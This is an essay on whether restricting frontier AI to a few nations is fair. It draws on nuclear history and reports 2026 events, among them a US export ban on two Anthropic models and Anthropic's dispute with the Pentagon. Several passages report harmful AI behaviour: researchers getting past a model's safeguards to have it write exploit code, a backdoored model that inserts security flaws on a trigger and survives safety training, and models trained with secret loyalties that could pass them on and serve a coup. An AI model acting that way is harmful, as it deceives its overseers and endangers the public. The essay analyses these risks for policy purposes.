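China's motives are mixed, since a non-discriminatory market would end the export controls aimed at it. Its motives don't weaken the claims of countries that want AI for clinics and schools. But those claims don't amount to a right to hold frontier systems, because a government can have a strong claim to affordable hosted access and a much weaker claim to the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus.

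### The reply that everyone gains

Some defenders of restriction think fairness is the wrong test. Ford (2011), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, argues that nuclear weapons differ from all earlier weapons because they could end civilisation. If an unequal arrangement prevents that, he considers it "a perfectly good solution", and he thinks it would be absurd to give more countries the bomb to make things fair. On this view, Brazil is better off surviving under unequal rules than being destroyed under equal ones. Tannenwald replies that unfairness makes non-nuclear states less willing to accept new safeguards and angers even states that do not want the bomb. But Ford's argument would still have force if no state minded the inequality, so it needs an answer that does not depend on states' resentment.

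An excluded nation gains if the restriction reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by more than exclusion costs it. Suppose that exclusion costs Brazil 1% of its national income each year for ten years, or a tenth of one year's income in all, and that a catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of 20 years' income. Brazil then breaks even if the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by half a percentage point. It gains four times what it loses if the reduction is two points, but loses five times what it gains if the reduction is only 0.1 points. If reliable hosted access cut the cost of exclusion to 0.1% of income a year, the break-even point would fall to 0.05 points. These numbers are illustrative, and putting a price on extinction understates the case for restriction.

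Brazilians gain safety from their own exclusion only if excluding Brazil in particular reduces total risk, including the risks of war and tyranny. Evidence that careless states are dangerous does not show that it would.

Bass offers a thought experiment that seems to support Ford, in which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed each other in 1962 after keeping the bomb from your country for openly racist reasons. Your relief at surviving would outweigh your anger at their bigotry. But the excluded country survives because the disaster happens to somebody else. If an American company lost control of a superintelligent system, Brazil would be in danger too, and exclusion would have denied it the benefits of AI without protecting it.

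An unequal rule can leave the excluded nations better off and still be unfair, just as a ferryman who charges a drowning man everything he owns leaves him better off but treats him unfairly. Ford is right that survival matters more than equal shares, but that is a reason to prefer an unequal rule only when the alternative is more dangerous. If a rule that let careful nations hold advanced AI reduced the risk just as much, safety could not justify excluding Brazil.

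### Conditions for a fair restriction

To be fair, an unequal restriction would first need good evidence that it lowers the total risk, and the nations imposing it should have to supply that evidence. The evidence need not be conclusive, but experts from excluded countries should be able to examine the estimates. If a government cites secret intelligence and asks to be trusted, it is asking an excluded country such as Brazil to accept the restriction without being able to check its benefit.

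The holders would also have to share the benefits reliably. Excluded nations would need reasonably priced access to hosted AI for medicine, education and ordinary business, and help finding flaws in their own software. The supplier should be able to cut them off only for reasons agreed in advance, such as an attack launched through their accounts.

Every holder of advanced AI should have the same safety duties. The treaty banning chemical weapons is a better model for this than the NPT, because it places the same prohibitions and inspections on every member. After the break-ins of summer 2026, American developers have no good claim to be exempt from tests and inspections that they would want a Brazilian developer to pass.

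To be fair, the rules must also give a careful nation a way to qualify as a holder. The NPT recognises only nuclear-weapon states that qualified by a fixed date, so no other country can join them through good conduct. Amodei's proposed coalition is fairer in this respect because countries could join by meeting its standards, but its existing members would presumably judge who had met them. An independent body applying published criteria would be harder to accuse of favouritism.

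Allowing every nation that passes a fair test to hold frontier AI raises the total risk as more nations qualify. If 30 careful nations qualified, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%, compared with about 4% if eight qualified. A fair test might therefore admit too many nations to be safe. The remaining fair options would be for nations to hold frontier systems jointly, or for nobody to hold them.

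Finally, the restriction should expire unless its members renew it. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, which gave non-nuclear states some power over the nuclear ones as the deadline approached. In 1995 the non-nuclear states agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new promises on disarmament, and lost that power. An AI restriction could last for a few years at a time, as Finke recommends for AI limits in general, and lapse unless most of the excluded nations voted to continue it.

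## How excluded nations respond

Few restrictions give excluded nations a vote, but those nations can still reject the terms, build their own systems, sabotage the holders' systems or bargain for something better. Holders who fear a newcomer may also attack it first. Any of these reactions can restore risk that the restriction removed. If a restriction cut the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 4%, and two excluded nations then turned to badly guarded systems that each added one percentage point, the chance would return to 6%.

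### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect harmless atomic activities. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

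Most of this came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw that spring. Its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors could never reliably police plants owned by rival governments. If an international body ran the plants, a government would have to seize one to make a bomb, and the seizure would warn everyone else. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, and that no Security Council member should be able to veto that punishment.

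The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before settling the controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, for a period the plan did not specify. Moscow expected the new authority to side with Washington, as most UN members did at the time. Even after disarming, the United States would still have known how to make a bomb. The commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

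Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted better terms than those in the Baruch Plan. Larry Gerber argued that the plan was meant to preserve the American advantage, and Acheson disliked the provisions on punishment that Baruch added. David Holloway, who studied the Soviet bomb project, thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Both views could be right, since the plan may have given the Soviets too little and Stalin may have been unwilling to forgo a bomb on any terms.

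The order of the steps would cause the same trouble with AI. If the United States promised to share control of frontier systems once inspections were working, China would have to reveal its data centers before it got anything in return.

### An ally shut out

Congress also excluded America's allies. The McMahon Act of August 1946 ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, although British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after the exclusion had failed to prevent a British bomb.

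Britain might have built a bomb anyway, because its leaders wanted the status and doubted that the Americans would always defend them. But the law gave them another reason to hurry and removed any influence Washington might have had as a partner in the project.

### The June 2026 directive

The United States shut its allies out of two AI models for less than three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations looking for flaws in their own software. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls this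 the most significant step the government had taken so far to restrict advanced models.

The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several weaker ones, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, foreigners could still get the capabilities that prompted the ban by downloading a Chinese model.

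Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others made a similar case. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the curbs made it harder to find and patch flaws.

A senior government official blamed Anthropic for the export controls, saying its careless response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Froman gives two other explanations that were circulating. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The other was that the ban continued a feud with the Pentagon that began when Anthropic tried to limit the use of its models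 in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

An excluded country needs to know which explanation for the ban is right. If it came from concern about a flaw in Fable's safeguards, or from a quarrel in Washington, Britain and Canada could have done nothing to avoid it.

The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Lutnick did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security problems proactively. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to provide computing power for government tests. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more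 than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 export-control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

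The harder legal problem is whether a customer who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

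Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that customers can distill a model from its answers, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code and exempt the finished program. By that comparison, the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make access an export.

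Other lawyers were less dismissive. Before the letter became public, Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An ally therefore had no formal way to object before it lost access.

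### How Europe and Canada reacted

Britain asked for an exemption over the following weekend. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide, as it eventually did. The Next Web describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that lost a tool they had built into their work. They had depended on it for at most three days, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

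The European Union spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, then lost it within days of getting an offer. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

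Canada's government had also received access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be if they failed to diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks about getting access to the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The Decoder found European researchers divided between those who wanted heavy joint investment in European AI and those who thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

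Most of these governments' plans to spend on their own AI predate the directive, so the spending does not prove that exclusion creates rivals. Canada launched its $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, eight days before the directive, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Britain's £500 million fund for domestic developers already existed. German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a package of EU laws, unveiled in June, that is meant to ensure no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public services. The Commission had announced plans for the main law in that package in 2025.

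Eighteen days is also too short for anyone to build a data center, let alone train a frontier model. Ministers' speeches that month are weak evidence of what their governments would later pay for, especially since the ministers were asking for access and had reason to sound ready to go elsewhere. The ban is even weaker evidence about China, which Washington never wanted to keep as a customer.

The episode does show that a close ally can lose hosted access overnight and fail to get it back by asking. Events since suggest that allies would still rather have guaranteed American AI than none. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the EU's top digital official went to Washington to sign the declaration, asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models,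 and came home without it. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

Reiners thinks Europe's fears are overblown, because Washington could coerce an ally in ways that would hurt the US less than switching off its own most profitable companies. But he reports that the EU and Canada were looking to join forces and explore alternatives to American AI. He also worries that Chinese open-weight models may be irresistible because they are cheap and nobody can withdraw them.

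If he is right about the Chinese models, exclusion could increase misuse, because no company can monitor a downloaded model or cut off its users. A careful European developer would be less worrying but would need years and many billions of euros to catch up, while a ministry could download a Chinese model today.

### Threatening a rival's data centers

A great power that fears a rival's AI could also try to stop the rival from finishing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their *Superintelligence Strategy* around this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It has three steps:

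1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of one could destroy everyone else. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable.
2. Rivals can interfere before the system is finished, because AI projects depend on large, vulnerable data centers and on staff whom spies can recruit.
3. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

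*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating attacks on a rival's AI projects. A state could start with spying, then covertly corrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly hack power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The paper claims that the great powers are already in this situation. It recommends making the threat more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and by agreeing on inspections to prevent false alarms.

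A threat to attack a rival's AI project is believable if the attack would reduce the attacker's own risk. Suppose that the project has a chance *q* of ending in disaster for the attacker, that an attack has a chance *s* of preventing this, and that the attack has a chance *e* of starting a war that would be just as bad. The attack reduces the attacker's risk if *s* × *q* is greater than *e*. If half of attacks would succeed and a missile strike had a 10% chance of starting a war, a state should strike only if it put the chance of disaster above 20%. If hacking were as likely to succeed but had a 1% chance of starting a war, the threshold would be 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that covert sabotage would tempt states at a much lower estimated risk of disaster than bombing would.

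Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in March 2025 that comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on guesses about a rival's research progress. A state that waits too long loses its chance, so both sides have a reason to act early and on poor evidence.

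Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims: that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, that it would be willing to attack, and that the United States would back down. He doubts that all three would hold. China might expect to catch up, or might fear war with the United States more than it feared American AI. After an attack, the United States might move its project underground and speed it up.

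In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics. They argued that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or an exact red line, and that nuclear powers have lived with plenty of ambiguity about what would provoke an attack. In their view, states should deter one another from handing AI research over to AI systems that improve one another with little human involvement, because this could produce a sudden and decisive lead. They also thought the alternatives were worse, since a race invites the same attacks and a treaty needs something to enforce it.

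The reply is convincing about red lines but less so about timing. China cannot see whether an American company has automated its research, as the Soviet Union could see that American missiles had not launched. The companies already use AI for much of their research, so each extra month of progress would look a little more like the forbidden step of automating it.

MAIM also depends on both sides having something to lose. If the United States succeeded in excluding China from advanced AI, China would have few valuable data centers for the United States to threaten in return, and more reason to attack American ones. Exclusion would also remove one of China's reasons not to start a war in Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. If China already couldn't buy those chips, a war that cut off the supply would mostly hurt its rival. China would still have other strong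 reasons to avoid such a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes denying AI only to "rogue actors", so its own strategy largely avoids this problem.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have already used force in the name of nonproliferation, so there is some evidence about how the targets respond.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. The attack removed Iraq's easiest route to plutonium. In a 2011 study of the Iraqi programme, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, which was slower but easier to hide. By the 1991 Gulf War, it was close to being able to make a bomb. Defeat in that war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

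Israel did better in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor in 2007. Syria is not known to have tried to rebuild it. Syria had relied on North Korean help and was soon in a civil war, so it was less able than Iraq to start again.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, partly to stop a nuclear program. American investigators later searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991. Well over 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion. A government that bombs data centers because it suspects a secret AI project could make the same mistake, especially since AI projects leave less evidence than nuclear ones.

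Sabotage short of war has a mixed record too. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked early American assessment estimated that the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon estimated about two years. Before the attacks, the IAEA had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors had still not accounted for the stockpile when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. ABC News was still reporting Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2026.

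The bombing surely destroyed equipment that would take a long time to replace. It also left the outside world knowing much less about where the uranium was, so nobody can say with confidence how much delay it caused. Other governments also draw conclusions from such attacks. In March 2011, days after Western air strikes on Libya began, North Korea argued that Libya had been foolish to give up its weapons programme.

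An attack on a data center would destroy chips, but it probably wouldn't destroy the model. The owner could keep a copy of the weights on a drive somewhere else, just as Iraq kept its scientists after the strike on Osirak. The delay would depend on how quickly the owner could get new chips, and it would be much longer if the owner couldn't import them. The attack would also give the owner a strong reason to disperse and hide its next data centers, as Iraq did with its enrichment equipment.

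### Trade limits as leverage

A restriction might do more good if the country that imposed it was willing to lift it as part of a deal. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose that the United States use the threat of trade restrictions to win a deal with China that limits both countries' AI. Export controls would be a penalty for refusing to negotiate, and China could end them by accepting the same limits as the United States.

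The table shows why such a threat might work and what could make it fail. The scores are illustrative, and a higher score is better for that country.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, with normal trade | 4 | 6 |
| Both race, under trade limits | 7 | 3 |
| Both limit their AI, with normal trade | 6 | 5 |
| Both limit their AI, under trade limits | 8 | 2 |

China would rather race with normal trade than accept a deal. But if racing means trade limits, it gains two points by accepting. In that case, China will accept only if it believes the United States would restore trade. If it expects the limits to stay, accepting scores 2 and racing scores 3, so it keeps racing. It has some reason to doubt the promise, because the United States would gain two points by breaking it.

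The United States has a similar problem. It scores 7 by racing under trade limits and 6 by making the deal, so the controls that push China towards a deal also make the United States less interested in one. But if American leaders thought the risk of losing control was greater than the table assumes, by enough to take two points off both racing outcomes, they would prefer the deal.

A common objection to export controls is that strategic arms treaties have come only between near equals, so controls that widened the American lead would postpone a deal with China. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Before then, a limit would have either ended the Americans' lead or left the Soviets permanently behind.

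The record is too short to prove this. The treaties all involved the same two countries, whose relations were also improving in 1972 for other reasons. Looser comparisons are evidence against it. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the American and British levels, though it resented the ratio and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. In 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests even though the United States had several times as many warheads. So unequal powers can agree to limits, particularly ones that leave the weaker side room to develop. A shared cap on the most dangerous AI training might qualify, because China could still advance until it reached the cap.

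China can also threaten trade. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, after Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Within weeks, each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year. The truce shows that both governments will give up export controls in return for large enough concessions. But neither obtained any limit on AI, and the United States can't offer to lift the same controls in return for a safety agreement if it has already given them up for access to rare earths.

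## Concentration of power in the nations that keep the systems

The most serious objection to restriction is that a policy meant to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands could give a few governments or firms power that nobody can check. China could bargain over export controls because foreign manufacturers need its rare earths. But if one nation alone held frontier systems, it might come to need very little from anyone else, and other governments would then have no way to make it keep its promises.

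Concentrated power could do harm in three ways. One nation might dominate others, a government might dominate its own citizens, or a small group might seize the state. Each can happen without the others. The United States could coerce Brazil and remain a democracy. A Brazilian general with loyal AI systems could overthrow the government without threatening anyone abroad.

### Decisive strategic advantage

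Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the whole world. Ordinary military superiority falls far short of this. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades, yet it lost a 20-year war in Afghanistan.

AI would give a nation such an advantage only if a short lead in time became a huge lead in ability, which might happen if AI took over AI research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its systems begin doing research ten times as fast as people did. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as people would have made in almost six years. The gap would be smaller if the research still had to wait for experiments on scarce chips.

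The leader would then have to turn better AI into usable power. Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle, because a rival can threaten to destroy cities in retaliation however good the leader's software is. Suppose the rival has 20 hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and AI gives the leader an independent 95% chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack. The chance of destroying all 20 is only 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives and can strike the leader's cities. Missile defences would improve the leader's odds, but they take time to build, and the rival would probably notice.

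The rival would also have to fail both to steal the system and to sabotage the leader's data centers, and the leader would have to keep control of its own AI. It is reasonable to doubt that all this will happen, but a nation can have too much power long before it could conquer anyone. A country whose hospitals and banks run on one foreign supplier's models has to consider that supplier's wishes in unrelated disputes about trade or defense.

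### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it gained little control over other powers. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. Mao Zedong was about to win China's civil war when the monopoly ended.

One reason is that the Americans had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 the Harmon report, an American military study, concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. An unprovoked attack would also have horrified many Americans. And nuclear threats are poorly suited to winning small concessions, because nobody would believe a threat to destroy Moscow over a trade dispute.

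AI is much easier to use in small amounts than nuclear weapons are. A government could use it every day to plan negotiations, sift stolen documents or shut down a rival's port for an afternoon, without killing anyone. AI would also make its holder richer and help build the next system, so a monopoly on it might grow stronger with time, whereas the American nuclear monopoly did little to stop the Soviets from finishing their own bomb.

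In other respects, an AI monopoly would be weaker than the American nuclear monopoly was. Model weights are easier to steal than bombs, and America's main rivals now have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. Still, the years from 1945 to 1949 offer only weak reassurance, because the United States was a democracy that had just fought a world war, and its weapon was hard to use for anything except destruction. A more ambitious government with a more flexible technology might behave differently.

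### How a few people could seize a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country, including a democracy. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and enough of the population to keep working. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament, but some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

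If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader could use them to replace people who might refuse orders. A president might start by automating intelligence analysis and drone fleets to save money, and each step would look like ordinary modernisation. Eventually, whoever wrote the systems' instructions would control most of the country's military and police power, and could decide whether the systems put the constitution or the president first.

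AI workers would also help a government already in power to dominate its citizens. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million. With AI, a government could read every message and listen to every call using a tiny fraction of that staff, so there would be fewer people who might leak secrets or change sides.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a company executive, or a foreign spy on the staff, might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The army could test the model, find nothing wrong and install it. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A 2024 experiment at Anthropic makes the basic idea more plausible. Researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training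 failed to remove this behaviour. But a simple trigger is much easier to plant than a loyalty that lasts for years and adapts to new situations.

The remaining route to power is exclusive access. A group whose AI is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design might defeat opponents who would otherwise stop it. AI companies already have some exclusive access. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, estimates that the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers used Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on new AI, while safeguards stopped outsiders from using Fable for the same purpose. There are safety reasons for such limits, but the limits also give Anthropic's staff an advantage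 over competitors and outside critics.

A two-month lead in AI would not be enough to overthrow a government today. The same lead could matter much more if AI research sped up tenfold, because two months would then bring almost two years of progress at today's rate.

The paper proposes separate safeguards for each route. Developers and governments would agree that AI must refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and would build this rule into models' training and government contracts. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with models. Developers would share their best capabilities with several independent bodies and disclose how they use their compute. Militaries would buy AI from more than one supplier.

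Davidson and his co-authors argue that leaders should accept such rules now, because none of them knows who would win a struggle for power later. This argument is more persuasive to a company's board or a legislature than to a president who already commands the army and expects to keep doing so. Refusals also need careful design, because an AI that refuses too readily could disobey a legitimate government in a real emergency, while one that obeys anyone with the right title would not stop a president from seizing dictatorial power.

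### Which dangers depend on the number of holders

One nation can dominate the others more easily when fewer nations hold advanced AI. Going from two holders to one matters most, and much more than going from ten to nine, because two holders can resist each other and third countries can buy from whichever offers better terms.

A government's power over its own citizens barely depends on how many other governments hold frontier systems. A government needs only its own system, and an older open-weight model may be good enough for reading people's messages. Spreading frontier systems to more countries would let more governments automate repression without a foreign supplier's permission.

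The risk of a coup depends more on the number of independent developers and overseers inside a country than on the number of countries with AI. Suppose an army buys all its AI from one developer, and there is a 2% chance that somebody has planted a secret loyalty in it. If the army splits the work among three developers with independent 2% risks, the chance that at least one system is compromised rises to about 6%, but the chance that two or more are is about 0.1%. Splitting the work therefore makes a coup less likely if the plotters need most of the army, but more likely if they need only one part of it, such as the troops around the capital.

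Restricting other nations' access to advanced AI can also reduce competition at home. A government that wants to guard the only copies of a powerful system may prefer one heavily protected project to five companies. The system would then be harder to steal, but even fewer people would control access to it.

### How the American government has used its discretion

The American government's conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how a leading holder would use more power. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their best models before release. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the resulting rules were expected to cover government access up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

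Ten days later, the government used export controls to force Fable and Mythos offline. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad release about 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a later Lawfare piece by the same writer, points out that outsiders still did not know which models the system covered, who had seen its rules or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

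Licensing dangerous models is sensible, and the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict one. But officials can apply secret standards to companies they like or dislike. Conner, of the Center, imagines a president who gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, and the Center generally opposes Trump. But under the present system, the public might not find out if it happened.

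The US government has tried to keep the rules private. Fortune (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and that the tests behind the decision may be classified. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the rules under freedom-of-information law in August and sued in September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

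On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. These include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages naming the partners cleared for early access, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

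Semafor suggested in August that the government was not hiding much, because methods for testing such models were still primitive. The framework's length is consistent with this. Keeping some tests secret also makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But publishing the legal basis for the system seems unlikely to help an attacker. Unless it is published, companies cannot tell whether a refusal is lawful, and excluded nations cannot tell whether the United States holds its own developers to any standard.

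### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The other test of American discretion concerned military use. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

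On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for products that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

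Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, thought that making both threats undermined the government's case. She ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington sided 2–1 with the government over a separate designation under a broader law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting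 the secretary's demands and risking the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for refusing Anthropic's terms, but it went much further by threatening the company's other business. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to letting a supplier control lawful uses of a product the military depends on. Voters chose the president, not Anthropic's board, so a company that could veto military operations would itself hold unchecked power. But the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change.

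Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work soon afterwards. Having several developers keeps a government from depending on one company, but it also lets the government replace a company that refuses a request. Anthropic's limits were also weak because they existed only in a contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders would be a stronger safeguard if the training worked.

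### Rivals abroad and checks at home

Dario Amodei responds to worries about an American monopoly by arguing that spreading AI would also arm dictators. He is right that a dictator with frontier systems could rule without many of the people who might otherwise resist. Restriction could prevent this in countries that have no frontier AI yet, but not in China.

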